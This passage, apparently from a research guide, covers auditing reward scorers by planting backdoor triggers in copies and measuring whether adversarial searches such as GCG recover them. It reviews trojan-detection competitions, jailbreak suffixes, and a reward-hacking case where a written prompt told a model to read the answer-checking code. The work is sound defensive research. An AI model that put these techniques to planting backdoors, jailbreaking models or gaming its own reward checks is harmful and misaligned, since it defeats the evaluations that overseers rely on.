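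Straznickas and colleagues also found that searching for the trigger of one output was much faster, sometimes taking only one to three steps, when the search started from the known trigger of an unrelated output. They could not explain this, but the planted triggers seemed to be connected inside the model. An auditor who plants several exploits in one copy of the scorer should therefore keep all of their triggers out of the search's starting strings, because a search of the original scorer has no planted trigger to start from.

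### A stronger string with no token in common

The hardest case for exact matching comes from a competition in which Rando, Croce and colleagues planted a different trigger in each of five Llama-2 chat models (*Competition Report*, 2024). Adding the trigger to any harmful question made the model answer it. For each model, teams had to find one string that made the answers as harmful as possible across a private set of 2,300 questions. A separate reward model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones.

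In the fourth model, the planted trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" lowered the average score from 3.18 to −5.18. One competitor, Krystof Mitka, found this exact trigger. A team called TML submitted a string that shared no token with it and brought the average down to −7.09. Exact matching would give Mitka full marks and TML none, although TML's string lowered the score further. TML's string was the only submission to beat a planted trigger on any of the five models.

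Exact matching looks even worse given how Mitka and TML found their strings on this model. Mitka's method found the exact match by comparing the models' embeddings to pick out suspicious tokens, which is one of the shortcuts that an audit has to forbid. TML found the stronger string, a complete mismatch, with a search guided by the model's derivatives, the kind that an audit is meant to test.

It is less clear that TML found the planted exploit. Their search looked for strings that made the model's usual refusal less likely. Such a string could be a general jailbreak, which gets past a model's safety training without any backdoor. These models were also easily disturbed. Random strings lowered the fourth model's average score on the public validation questions from 3.33 to 0.80.

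Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, studied the same ambiguity in image classifiers. They call a pattern an alternative trigger if it differs from the planted one but leads the network's internal activations into the same region. To find such patterns, they measured the average change in activations that the planted trigger caused, then scored candidates on both moving activations in that direction and producing the target label. One repair method reduced the planted trigger's success rate to 8–21% on a set of small photographs, but alternative triggers still succeeded 74–87% of the time on the repaired models.

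Abad and colleagues conclude that a defender need not recover the original trigger. They also warn that a high success rate does not show that a pattern uses the backdoor, since an ordinary adversarial attack can produce the target label without it. They fit each pattern to a single image, so their results are weaker evidence about fixed strings that must work on many targets. An auditor could still use the activation measurement to examine a string after the search ends, but using it during the search would reveal the planted trigger.

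### Side effects in a benchmark of 800 backdoored models

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test of trigger recovery, scores it exactly. Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into six chat models with between one billion and 70 billion parameters, producing roughly 800 backdoored models. Some backdoors stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and others made it label harmful prompts as safe or write negatively, in some cases only about a particular person. The triggers ranged from the single token "pls" to a whole style of slang. The team poisoned between 1% and 10% of the training examples, and for every configuration they trained a matched clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean model for comparison.

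Planting the backdoors changed more than the triggered behaviour. In an accompanying post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compare models with refusal and sentiment backdoors to clean fine-tunes on four standard benchmarks. Scores on three barely differed, but on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the differences in accuracy ranged from about −7.5 to +10 percentage points. Fine-tuning in general does not explain these differences, because the clean models were fine-tuned too.

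Many unplanted tokens also produced the target behaviour. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts, then ranked these tokens and the planted trigger by success rate. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. But on one Qwen model that classified prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens also flipped the label, so coming first was uninformative. On the refusal version of that model, the trigger ranked 345th. This test also isn't really a search, because the experimenters put the trigger on the list themselves.

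Triggers based on a topic were even harder to match exactly, because a model trained on one has no single correct string to recover. Hughes and colleagues trained one Llama model to respond to various phrases for Joe Biden, and it also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%.

Gradient-guided search (GCG) recovered the planted trigger in 0% of cases, as did a variant designed to also weaken the model's internal representation of refusal. This figure measures only exact recovery, because both searches found other strings that produced the harmful behaviour. Hughes and colleagues describe these strings as generic jailbreaks, and the variant found more effective ones. Ordinary GCG was also optimising five-token suffixes, whereas the simplest trigger had one token.

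A scan based on curvature recovered the trigger 42% of the time. It starts from a number B that measures how strongly the model's activations represent refusal. The scan then asks how much a change in the input x would alter B's dependence on the weights θ:

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}.$$

Here σ₁ is the largest factor by which M can stretch a small change in the input, and ρ compares σ₁ with and without the candidate string c. Hughes and colleagues expected a planted trigger to disconnect the refusal behaviour from the weights that normally produce it, which would make ρ small. They expected a jailbreak to lower B while disconnecting the behaviour less. In their data, keeping only strings with ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the successful unplanted strings and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

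That is useful for catching a saboteur, but it is the wrong filter for a reward audit. The original scorer has no planted trigger, so every exploit in it is the kind this scan is designed to discard. An auditor who chose the curvature scan over gradient search because of the 42% would be choosing it for its ability to recognise planting. The method is incomplete even for backdoors. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the workshop version of the study, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoors.

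### Re-scoring the string on three models

The auditor of a scorer has the model from before the planting, which Hughes and colleagues' defender lacks. After the search, the auditor can also score the resulting string on that original model and on the clean fine-tuned control.

*BadEngram* (2026), a paper on backdoors in language models with a separate memory component, shows why comparison with a clean model is useful. It reports how often each model complied with harmful requests with and without the trigger phrase "drifting foundry sway". The clean model complied with 2.6% of requests without the phrase and 7.8% with it, while the backdoored model complied with 0.0% and 67.0%. The phrase therefore raised compliance by 5.2 percentage points even without a backdoor. Subtracting this from the backdoored model's 67.0-point increase leaves 61.8 points attributable to the backdoor.

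The same subtraction works for likelihood lift. The part of a string's lift that comes from the planted exploit is

$$A(z) = g_{\text{planted}}(z) - g_{\text{control}}(z),$$

where each g is measured against an empty slot in the same model. For functional recovery, both the lift on the planted copy and A should reach the threshold. A alone is not enough, because a string that does nothing on the copy and lowers the control's score by 0.1 would have an A of 0.1 without earning any reward.

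The table applies this rule to invented lifts, with a threshold of 0.06.

| Planted copy | Original | Clean fine-tuned control | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.02 | Planted effect found |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | Natural exploit found |
| 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.09 | Damage from fine-tuning |
| 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.09 | Natural exploit and planted effect together |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.02 | Natural exploit that the control's training removed |
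| 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.02 | Nothing found |

**Planted effect found** is the result the positive control was built to produce, whether or not the string resembles the trigger. It may include unintended triggers that the planting created. The control copy helps identify some of these if the auditor trained it to respond to a marker outside the auxiliary slot, as suggested earlier, because it then shares the side effects of learning such a switch. Strings that work only on the planted copy are most likely using the trigger's own switch. They count as recoveries, although a very easy recovery means the planted exploit was easier to find than the auditor intended.

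Finding **a natural exploit** matters more than finding the planted one, because a natural exploit works on the original scorer. The audit then no longer has a negative result to interpret. Such weaknesses are common in other kinds of model. Tao, Wang and colleagues found 315 natural backdoors in 56 image and text models that nobody had tampered with (*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, 2022). In one sentiment classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" turned 90% of positive reviews negative. If the search keeps returning a natural exploit, the auditor still doesn't know whether the search could have found the planted one. Rerunning it with the natural exploit and its close variants banned would help to answer that.

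**Damage from fine-tuning** is evidence about the copy, not the scorer under audit. The auditor can fix it by training a new copy with more ordinary strings in the anchoring data, especially strings like the one the search found.

Researchers without access to the original model have had to infer from its internals whether a trigger was planted or natural. *EX-RAY* (2021) does this for image classifiers by comparing the internal features that separate two classes with the features that a trigger changes. If the two sets largely agree, the method treats the trigger as natural. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a large research programme on detecting backdoors, still lists reliable ways of telling malicious triggers from natural vulnerabilities as future work. The auditor of a scorer can largely replace this inference with three measurements.

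### Confirming the string on fresh targets

The lifts in the table have to be measured on targets that the search did not use. A search keeps the string that scored best, and the best score among many is partly luck. With 20 targets per string, the standard error is about 0.036, so the best of 512 strings with no effect would be expected to show a lift of about 0.11, almost as much as the planted trigger's 0.12. After 500 steps with 512 strings each, the best of 256,000 would show about 0.16.

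These figures assume independent errors. Candidates in a real search share targets and often most of their tokens, so the inflation is probably smaller, but it is still too large to ignore when the planted effect is between 0.04 and 0.2.

In the worked example, the auditor could search on 19 of the 38 test papers and confirm on the other 19. The split should be by paper because a string could be suited to one author's notation, and testing it on more equations from the same paper could then wrongly confirm it. Ten equations from each of the 19 confirmation papers give 190 fresh targets and a standard error of roughly 0.012, or somewhat more if equations within a paper behave alike. The auditor should score all three models on the same targets, so differences between the targets partly cancel out.

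Confirming several finalists brings back a little of the bias. With ten useless finalists and 190 targets each, the best would show a lift of around 0.018, well below the threshold of 0.06. Hwang and Seok's analysis shows why this stays manageable. For success rates at least η away from the threshold, their bound on the chance of misjudging any of L candidates, with r fresh inputs for each, is

$$2L\,e^{-2r\eta^2}.$$

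The number of inputs needed per candidate grows only with the logarithm of L, the number of candidates. With η at 0.1 and an allowed failure rate of 5% for the whole procedure, the formula gives 335 inputs per candidate for ten candidates and 565 for a thousand. The bound applies to yes-or-no outcomes, but lifts can vary over a wider range, so the measured standard error is a more practical guide for a scorer.

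The auditor should confirm strings under the same conditions as the real audit, including the prompt, floor and numerical precision. Straznickas and colleagues measured a success rate of 100% on their own system but 97% and 98% on the competition's leaderboards. They traced the difference to low-precision arithmetic, which gave slightly different results when the batch size changed.

Fresh targets protect against choosing a lucky string, but not against tuning the search to one planted exploit. An auditor who adjusts the settings until the search finds "copper thesis window" has shown only that some settings find that trigger. It is fairer to tune the search on some planted copies and count recoveries on others with different triggers. The confirmation papers also lose their value if the auditor looks at the results, changes the search and uses them again.

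When no finalist passes, the search log can help explain why. The auditor can re-score the most promising discarded strings from the log on fresh targets. If one of them works, the search reached the exploit but discarded it, and scoring each candidate on more targets may fix that. If none works, the search probably never reached a working string, and more careful scoring would not have helped.

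## Which searches find which planted exploits

Whether a search finds a planted exploit depends on how it chooses the next string to try and how the scorer scores strings that are nearly right. A search that builds up "copper thesis window" one token at a time needs "copper thesis door" to score a little better than "marble thesis door". If the two score the same, the scores don't guide the search toward "copper".

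### Gradient-guided search

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search that *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* used to force chosen text from chat models, works on any score that has derivatives with respect to the input. For a likelihood scorer, the natural objective is the average lift over a batch of m targets:

$$G(z) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[L(X_j, z) - L(X_j)\big].$$

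The second term is the same for every z, so it does not affect which string wins. The scorer receives each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the token's own place and zeros elsewhere. If e with the subscript v is the one-hot vector of token v, the estimated effect of putting v at position i is

$$\hat{\delta}_i(v) = (e_v - e_{z_i})^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_{z_i}} G(z).$$

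Each step of the search then has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient at every position. This gives an estimate for every possible single-token swap. A 20-token string and a vocabulary of 150,000 allow three million of them.
2. List the tokens with the highest estimates at each position, for example the top 256, and draw a few hundred swaps at random from these lists.
3. Make each of these swaps in a separate copy of the string, and score every copy on the batch.
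4. Move to the copy with the highest average lift and start again.

Re-scoring is necessary because the gradient predicts the effect of a very small change to the one-hot vector, whereas a swap replaces the whole vector. In a made-up example, the gradient might predict a gain of 0.12 from "ladder" and 0.09 from "window", while the real changes are −0.01 and +0.04. The search would keep "window". The gradient therefore only has to place a useful token among the top 256 of 150,000.

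As published, GCG moves to the best new string even if it scores lower than the current one. This can help the search escape a local optimum, but it can also lose a good string, so the auditor should record the best one found so far. The version Skapars and colleagues used as a baseline accepts only improvements.

To find one string for many prompts, the published version of GCG starts with a single prompt and adds another each time the string succeeds on all the current ones. With a likelihood scorer, it is better to use the whole batch from the beginning, because the scorer has no equivalent of success to trigger each addition. A search that started with one equation would also tend to copy that equation's symbols into the string, which would rarely help with other targets.

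A floor such as Ranard's requires another change to the search, because target tokens below the floor contribute nothing to the gradient. GCG uses the gradient only to propose swaps, so the auditor can compute it from the raw log-likelihood and then score the candidates with the floored reward. The search would still propose few sharpening exploits, because they lower the raw score, but it would no longer reject the ones it tried.

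### Searches that use only scores

Random search replaces one randomly chosen token with another and keeps the change if the score rises. It is a good baseline because it needs only the score and is easy to implement correctly, but nearly all its attempts try useless tokens.

Genetic search keeps several good strings at once. It cuts and joins them, swaps tokens between them, shuffles them, and keeps the best results. This helps when two strings each contain part of a working combination.

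A language model can also write the candidates for a search. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote prompts for a model that answered multiple-choice questions, some of which included the code that checked the answer. In a run whose settings suggested hacking, Gemini wrote a prompt that told the model to find this code and give whatever answer it accepted. The measured reward was 0.90 and the true reward was 0.38. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write triggers for a poisoned classifier.

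Of these methods, model-written search is the closest to training, where the rewarded model also writes its own strings. It can find exploits that token swaps in a short slot cannot. When *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* rewarded a model for the likelihood of its own responses, their average length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of distinct token pairs fell from 0.713 to 0.177. A search limited to 20 tokens would never find an exploit that depends on such length. But a model that writes fluent English will rarely try a string of unrelated tokens.

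| Search | What it needs from the scorer | What it reaches most easily |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | Weights and derivatives | Unrelated tokens |
| Random search | Scores | Strings a few lucky swaps away |
| Genetic search | Scores | Combinations of partly working strings |
| Model-written search | Scores, and a separate model to write | Fluent phrases and instructions |

### How partial rewards set the difficulty

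Suppose the auditor plants "copper thesis window" so that each of its tokens raises the lift, in any order and anywhere in a 20-token slot. Position may well matter little in practice, as *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found in chat models. Of the three million possible first swaps in a random search, 60 add a trigger token, or one in 50,000. About one swap in 79,000 then adds the second token, and one in 167,000 adds the third. If the search recognises every improvement, it needs about 300,000 attempts on average. GCG scores 256,000 strings in 500 steps of 512. Random search with that many attempts would have roughly an even chance of completing the trigger, so a GCG search that passed this control would have shown little advantage over random search.

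The control becomes much more informative if partial triggers earn a reward only when their tokens are adjacent and in the right order. For instance, once the string contains "thesis", only two of the three million swaps help: "copper" just before it or "window" just after it. Random search with 256,000 attempts would succeed less than 1% of the time. GCG could still succeed quickly if the gradient put the right swaps on its lists, because with 20 lists of 256 tokens and 512 draws per step, it would try each listed swap about once every ten steps.

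If only the complete trigger works, a random 20-token string contains it about once in 190 trillion attempts, and the gradient offers little help. Because a language model responds smoothly to mixtures of tokens, a slight gradient might remain even where all real near-misses score the same, but an auditor cannot rely on it. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), the trigger contains a cryptographic hash, so near-misses earn no credit, and a GCG-style search recovered 0% of the secrets.

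Partial rewards must also stand out from the noise. If the first trigger token adds only 0.04 to the score and the search scores each string on 20 targets, a useless candidate will often score higher by chance. A control with partial rewards can therefore still behave like an all-or-nothing trigger.

### The 2024 competition

The 2024 competition run by Rando and colleagues tested many of these methods on the same planted triggers. The organisers trained five seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 models to refuse harmful requests, using examples people had labelled for safety. They inserted a trigger into 25% of the training examples and reversed the preference in those examples, so each model learned to comply whenever its trigger was present. The five triggers varied in length and style so that no method could succeed by relying on one kind of string.

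Each entry contained one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. The strings could not contain instructions or make a model give the same harmful answer every time. A team's total was the sum of the reward model's average scores for the five models, and lower totals were better. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

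There were 12 valid entries. The models' total was 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. TML won with −33.4, followed by Krystof Mitka with −29.7 and a team called Cod with −20.4. Four more entries scored between −19.1 and −11.6. The remaining five scored above zero, and one of these did slightly worse than no trigger.

The top two teams compared five poisoned models, which an auditor would not have. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. Both teams guessed that training had changed the embeddings of the trigger tokens the most, because those tokens appeared unusually often in the poisoned data. They had no clean model for comparison, but the five poisoned models shared a base model and had different triggers, so the teams could use each one as a reference for the others.

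TML compared each model with the four others. In each comparison, it took the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings were farthest apart in the two models, then kept only the tokens that appeared in all four lists. This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the first. TML then ran random search on five-token strings. The full vocabulary of 32,001 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² such strings, while 62 candidates allow fewer than a billion. When TML used gradients instead of embedding distances, on models that tended to refuse in the same words, it restricted random search to the 1,024 most promising tokens based on the gradient.

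Mitka averaged each token's distances and then looked for the best order of the leading candidates. To do this, Mitka compared how differently the five models represented each permutation internally, instead of scoring it with the reward model. For "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. Mitka used the hint about readable English to help guess "Global" and "ing", and missed only the exclamation mark.

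Cod relied mainly on a genetic algorithm that kept the five best strings and used GCG to improve them. The reward model scored text generated by the chat models, so Cod could not differentiate the reward with respect to the trigger. The team instead searched for strings that raised the likelihood of harmful answers sampled from an older poisoned model, which also took less computation. A likelihood scorer needs no such substitute because its reward is already a likelihood, so in this respect it is easier to search than a chat model.

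The totals don't show the large differences between the models. The table gives the score drop caused by each team's string as a share of the drop caused by the planted trigger.

| Planted trigger | TML | Mitka | Cod |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 66% | 58% | 60% |
| Digits and punctuation | 98% | 93% | 78% |
| SpyL4bb | 97% | 88% | 86% |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 123% | 100% | 96% |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 91% | 98% | 16% |

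Embedding comparison made the biggest difference on the last model. TML and Mitka, which used it, scored −6.73 and −7.33, close to the planted trigger's −7.52, while no other team got below −1.23. Without the comparison, the competition would have offered almost no evidence that this trigger could be found. Rando and colleagues note that defenders are unlikely to have several models with the same base and different triggers, and they call for methods that don't need them. An unmodified scorer doesn't come with such a set of models, so Cod's results are a better guide than TML's to what a search could achieve in an audit.

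On "CalatheaOrnata", six teams using various methods scored between −5.7 and −7.0, but none of their strings resembled the trigger, which scored −12.0. The teams had probably found a general weakness of the model. Something similar may have happened with "ILoveAppleJuice". Rando and colleagues write that only TML beat a planted trigger, but their leaderboard shows that a second team, A_struggling_day, also beat the trigger on the same model, scoring −6.02 against the trigger's −5.18. Neither team's string contained any recognisable part of the trigger.

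Partial triggers clearly earned partial rewards on the other three models. TML's string for "SpyL4bb" was "broL4bbIll", which shares only the last four characters of the trigger and had 97% of its effect. Cod's string for the punctuation trigger contained a short run of the same symbols among unrelated words. The searches could therefore progress in small steps. The unusually high poisoning rate may have contributed. Rando and colleagues say 5% is enough to plant such a trigger, and leave open whether the winning methods would work at lower rates.

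### Recovery by trigger length and type

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) observed that none of the search methods it reviewed had been shown to recover a language model's real trigger. Two later studies recovered real triggers with a search that builds strings one token at a time. It scores every token in the vocabulary on its own, keeps the best 10 or 20, tries every possible second token before and after each of these, and again keeps the best. It stops when another token no longer helps much. With ten candidates kept at each stage, finding a two-token trigger takes about 21 times as much computation as scoring the vocabulary once, and a three-token trigger about 51 times. Computation grows this slowly only because the search assumes that part of a trigger scores well by itself.

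That assumption can fail even when partial triggers have an effect, because natural strings may score higher. *CSO-LLM* gives an example from a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, with the planted trigger "Tell me seriously". Among single tokens, "seriously" ranked 830th at turning negative reviews positive, behind words such as "Effective" and "infectious", so a search that kept the best 20 would have discarded it immediately.

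The remedy in that study, class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), penalises strings that act on the model in the same way as ordinary positive text. If φ(x) is the model's internal state after reading x, the penalty for a string z is the average cosine similarity

$$C(z) = \operatorname{mean}_{x,\,x'}\,\cos\big(\phi(x,z)-\phi(x),\; \phi(x')-\phi(x)\big),$$

where x is a negative review and x′ a positive one. Words of praise move the state towards that of a positive review, whereas the planted trigger changes the answer by another route. With the penalty, "seriously" rose from 830th place to second.

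Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, applied the same search to summarisation models with triggers that made summaries longer. Because length is graded, this experiment is somewhat closer to likelihood lift than classification is. They poisoned 2% of the requests for short summaries in four models of 0.6 to 12 billion parameters. Two triggers were neutral phrases placed before the request. The third replaced "Tersely summarize" with "Briefly summarize", so that a request for a short summary produced a long one. The table gives counts of recovered trigger tokens over ten models in each setting, with the range across settings.

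| Trigger | Length alone | With CSO penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "seriously" (1 token) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| "Tell me seriously" (3 tokens) | 7–19 of 30 | 24–30 of 30 |
| "Briefly" (2 tokens) | 0 of 20 | 14–19 of 20 |

The search without the penalty found plenty of strings that lengthened the summaries. Its top candidates included "Expanded", "extensively" and "Detailed", which are explicit requests for more text and also work on clean models. These other strings made the exact synonym trigger hard to recover, although it was easy to set off. The poisoned models also wrote long summaries after "succinctly" and "compactly", which never appeared as triggers in training.

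Gradient-guided methods did badly in *CSO-LLM*'s own comparison. On a small Qwen model that sorted questions by topic, neither GBDA nor a search that chose tokens by their estimated effect recovered any of the 30 tokens of "Tell me seriously" in any of four settings. The CSO search recovered 22 to 30. These counts measure exact recovery, so the gradient methods may have found other strings that changed the answer just as well.

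For the same reason, an auditor of a scorer should leave the CSO penalty out of the main search. The penalty steers the search away from strings that work through the model's ordinary associations, and a naturally occurring content-free prefix may well be one. The penalty is more useful in a second run on the planted copy, when a natural exploit keeps ranking first and the auditor wants to know whether the search could also find the planted one.

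*CSO-LLM* also includes a small positive control. To choose the internal layer and the penalty weight, it makes copies of the suspect model, plants the known trigger "nb cf" in half of them, and picks the settings that best separate the two groups. These settings then worked on models with the trigger "Tell me seriously", which differs from "nb cf" in length and style. This suggests that settings tuned on one planted trigger can carry over to another, at least for classifiers.

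SODA, Skapars and colleagues' method for reconstructing a model's input, has had some success with longer triggers. It represents each position as a weighted mixture of all tokens, adjusts the weights by gradient descent and periodically restarts. On a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model from the 2023 challenge, it recovered six planted triggers exactly in under 1,000 iterations. Some were lists of ordinary words, such as "older filter then brands external", and others were random characters. Skapars and colleagues do not say how many triggers they looked for, so the recovery rate is unknown.

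SODA also had far more information than an auditor would, because it was given the output probabilities that the real trigger produces. The auditor of a scorer does not know what probabilities a working prefix would produce, and can only search for more lift. In a test on inputs of up to three tokens, SODA recovered 99.9% of the inputs when given all the probabilities for one output token, 34.7% when given the top ten, and 0.7% when given only the output token itself.

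Recovery also fell steeply with input length on a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose vocabulary is about as large as that of Ranard's smaller scorer. With full information, SODA recovered 93.8% of inputs with three tokens, 42.4% with five and 0.4% with eight. Natural text was easier to recover than random tokens. On the smallest model, recovery was 95.7% for passages similar to the model's training data and 79.5% for random strings.

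SODA's advantage over other methods also depends on the objective. When the searches matched output probabilities, GCG recovered only 11.8% of the same random strings, with similar computing time. When the searches had only the output text, SODA recovered 3.6% and GCG 1.7%. An auditor therefore cannot choose a search for a likelihood scorer from results on another task, and would do better to compare searches on planted copies.

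### Several short runs or one long run

*Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using 500 GCG steps to find one string that makes a chat model comply with many different requests. The usual way is a single run. The alternative starts with ten runs of 30 steps, continues the four most promising for another 50 steps each, and returns the best string from either stage. The single run succeeded on 43.7% of requests and the broader search on 78.7%.

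Part of this gain came from a better way of choosing strings. A low average loss can hide poor results on difficult requests, because the search keeps improving on requests that already succeed. Xiao and colleagues therefore also considered how many requests fell below a loss threshold and how high the loss was on the harder half. The success rate was 55.0% when they used these criteria only to decide which runs to continue, and 65.2% when they used them only for the final choice. With the total fixed at 500 steps, starting several runs generally worked better than starting one, and ten often worked best. The exact figures deserve some caution because, according to an appendix note, the standard deviations in one table are placeholders.

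Training against a likelihood scorer would reward the average lift, so there is less reason to replace that measure when choosing the final string. Checking the harder half of the targets partway through the search could still help by exposing strings that fit only a few equations. Restarts make sense in either case because GCG changes one token at a time. A run that has filled its slot with slightly helpful tokens has to give some of them up before it can assemble a trigger, and a new run does not. But restarts don't help with a trigger that works only when complete, since every run would have to find it by chance.

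### Pairing a search with an exploit

The results suggest planting different exploits to test different searches. The pairings below are a judgement based on results from classifiers and chat models, since nobody appears to have tested them on a likelihood scorer.

| Planted exploit | Search it tests best | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One token | None, but useful for checking the code | A scan of the vocabulary finds it |
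| Three tokens, partial reward in any order | Random or genetic search | Too easy for GCG |
| Three to five tokens, partial reward only in order | GCG | Partial rewards may be lost in noise |
| Fluent phrase with working paraphrases | Model-written search | Natural phrases may score higher |
| Several tokens, no partial reward | None | Every search fails |

Finding a one-token trigger shows only that the search code runs and records the score properly. Failing to find an all-or-nothing trigger is just as uninformative. If a search finds one, the auditor should first suspect a leak, such as part of the trigger appearing in the starting string.

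Between these extremes, the most useful copy is one on which the search usually succeeds and a simpler search that scores the same number of strings almost never does. For GCG, the simpler search is random token replacement. For model-written search, it is the same model writing strings without seeing their scores. If the model produces the planted phrase that way, the phrase was too obvious, and finding it does not show that the search can learn from the reward.

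## From recovery rates to a search budget

Once an auditor has planted copies of the scorer and a search suited to them, they can decide how long to search by measuring how many of the planted exploits the search finds after 100, 500 or 5,000 steps. Many published GCG experiments stop after 500 steps, but there is no particular reason to use that number for a new scorer.

### The recovery curve

Let T be the budget that a search has used when it first holds a string that passes the functional recovery test, with T = ∞ if it never finds one. The recovery curve gives the share of planted exploits that the search finds within a budget b:

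$$R(b) = \Pr(T \le b).$$

The budget can be measured in iterations, scorer queries or computation. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of multi-turn attacks on AI agents, treats the number of strategies an attacker has to try in the same way. It also summarizes the curve by the area under it, which is larger when successes come early. The area is useful for comparing two searches that both eventually recover 80% of exploits, but choosing a budget requires the curve itself.

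The auditor can save the best string at a few checkpoints and score the saved strings on fresh targets later, rather than run the recovery test after every iteration. Hwang and Seok measured recovery curves this way in a side experiment on image classifiers. They searched for a small pattern of white pixels that makes a classifier assign other images to the attacker's class, using 96 queries for each pattern tried. A pattern counts as recovered if it works on at least 90% of held-out images. The rates below are averages over 24 sets of models, with five trials each, for a search whose only feedback is whether each image was assigned to the attacker's class.

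| Queries | BadNet | GRASP | BELT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 10.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 8,192 | 37.5% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 32,768 | 86.7% | 8.3% | 0% |

The columns show three ways of planting the backdoor. BadNet trains the model on images with the trigger. GRASP also uses correctly labelled images with noise on the trigger's pixels, and BELT+ also uses correctly labelled images with one of the trigger's nine pixels missing. An auditor who tested only BadNet copies would think 32,768 queries were nearly enough, but the same search found nothing on BELT+ copies with that budget. Hwang and Seok developed the search on these same models, so even the BadNet figures may be optimistic.

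### Runs that stop early or never succeed

Suppose an auditor runs a search for up to 500 iterations on each of ten planted copies. The search recovers four exploits, at iterations 80, 150, 240 and 400. One run crashes at iteration 200, and the other five reach 500 without finding anything. The four successes took 218 iterations on average, but with a budget of 218 iterations per copy, the search would have recovered only two of the ten exploits.

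The crashed run is a censored observation. The auditor knows that recovery would have taken more than 200 iterations, but not how many more. Counting the run as a failure gives a recovery rate of 40%, and leaving it out gives 44%. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard method for such data, uses the run for as long as it lasted:

$$\hat R(b) = 1 - \prod_{t_i \le b}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

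Here dᵢ is the number of recoveries at iteration tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number of runs still going just before it. In the example, the estimate at 500 iterations is

$$1 - \tfrac{9}{10}\cdot\tfrac{8}{9}\cdot\tfrac{6}{7}\cdot\tfrac{5}{6} \approx 0.43.$$

This works only if the reason for stopping was unrelated to the search's chance of success, as is usually the case with a crash. A run that the auditor stopped because it looked hopeless should count as a failure.

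Leaving out the hardest cases can distort the result much more than a single crash can. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) randomly altered harmful requests and measured how often chat models complied. When Biroli kept the requests that never succeeded as censored observations, the fit for one Llama model gave a typical success rate of about 6% per attempt. Dropping the hardest requests gave about 13%, which makes the model look twice as easy to attack.

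*COCO*, a guide to benchmarking optimisation algorithms (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), calculates the effort per success by dividing the total effort in all runs by the number of successes. The ten runs above used 3,570 iterations for four recoveries, or about 890 iterations per recovery. This estimates how long the search would take if the auditor kept restarting it until it succeeded. The calculation needs at least one success, and the estimate can be too high when the auditor imposed the limit on each run for the test and fewer than half the runs succeeded, as here.

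Hansen and colleagues also simulate restarts. They draw recorded runs at random until they get a successful one, then add up the lengths of all the runs drawn. Both calculations treat the runs as repetitions of one problem. Planted exploits may differ greatly in difficulty, so an auditor should draw only from runs on the same copy.

### The budget rule

The recovery curve leads to a simple rule for setting the budget:

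1. State the kind and size of exploit and the recovery rate wanted. An example is 90% of three-token triggers with partial rewards and a lift of 0.12 per token.
2. Tune the search on one group of planted copies, then measure its recovery curve on another group without changing it.
3. Read off the smallest budget at which the curve reaches the wanted rate, allowing for the limited number of copies.
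4. Freeze the settings and run the search on the real scorer with at least that budget.

The frozen settings include the slot length, the number of candidates per step, the number of targets per candidate and the restart rule. A budget measured with one set of settings can be badly wrong for another. For example, tuning made GCG about seven times faster in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge.

Running the search beyond the minimum budget is sensible because real exploits may be harder to find than planted ones. The extra budget should go into more iterations or restarts of the same search. If the search's settings depend on the total budget, as when it narrows its list of candidates on a fixed schedule, the longer version is a different search and needs its own recovery curve.

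*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar quantity for attacks on chat models. It is the computation at which a chosen share of attacks succeeds, or infinity if they never reach that share. But the paper averages the computation over all requests, and an attack stops once it succeeds. The average is suitable for comparing how much computation attackers need, but an auditor who used it as a limit would stop too soon. The ten runs above averaged 357 iterations under a limit of 500, whereas on a scorer with no exploits every run goes to the limit.

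Sometimes no search budget reaches the target recovery rate. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised attack strings on a model with half a billion parameters and tried them on one with eight billion. The success rate rose over the first few steps, then levelled off at about 15% within the ten steps they allowed. An auditor might similarly search a small scorer and transfer the strings to the large one to save money. If recovery on planted copies of the large scorer levels off below the target, the auditor has to change the search or settle for a weaker claim.

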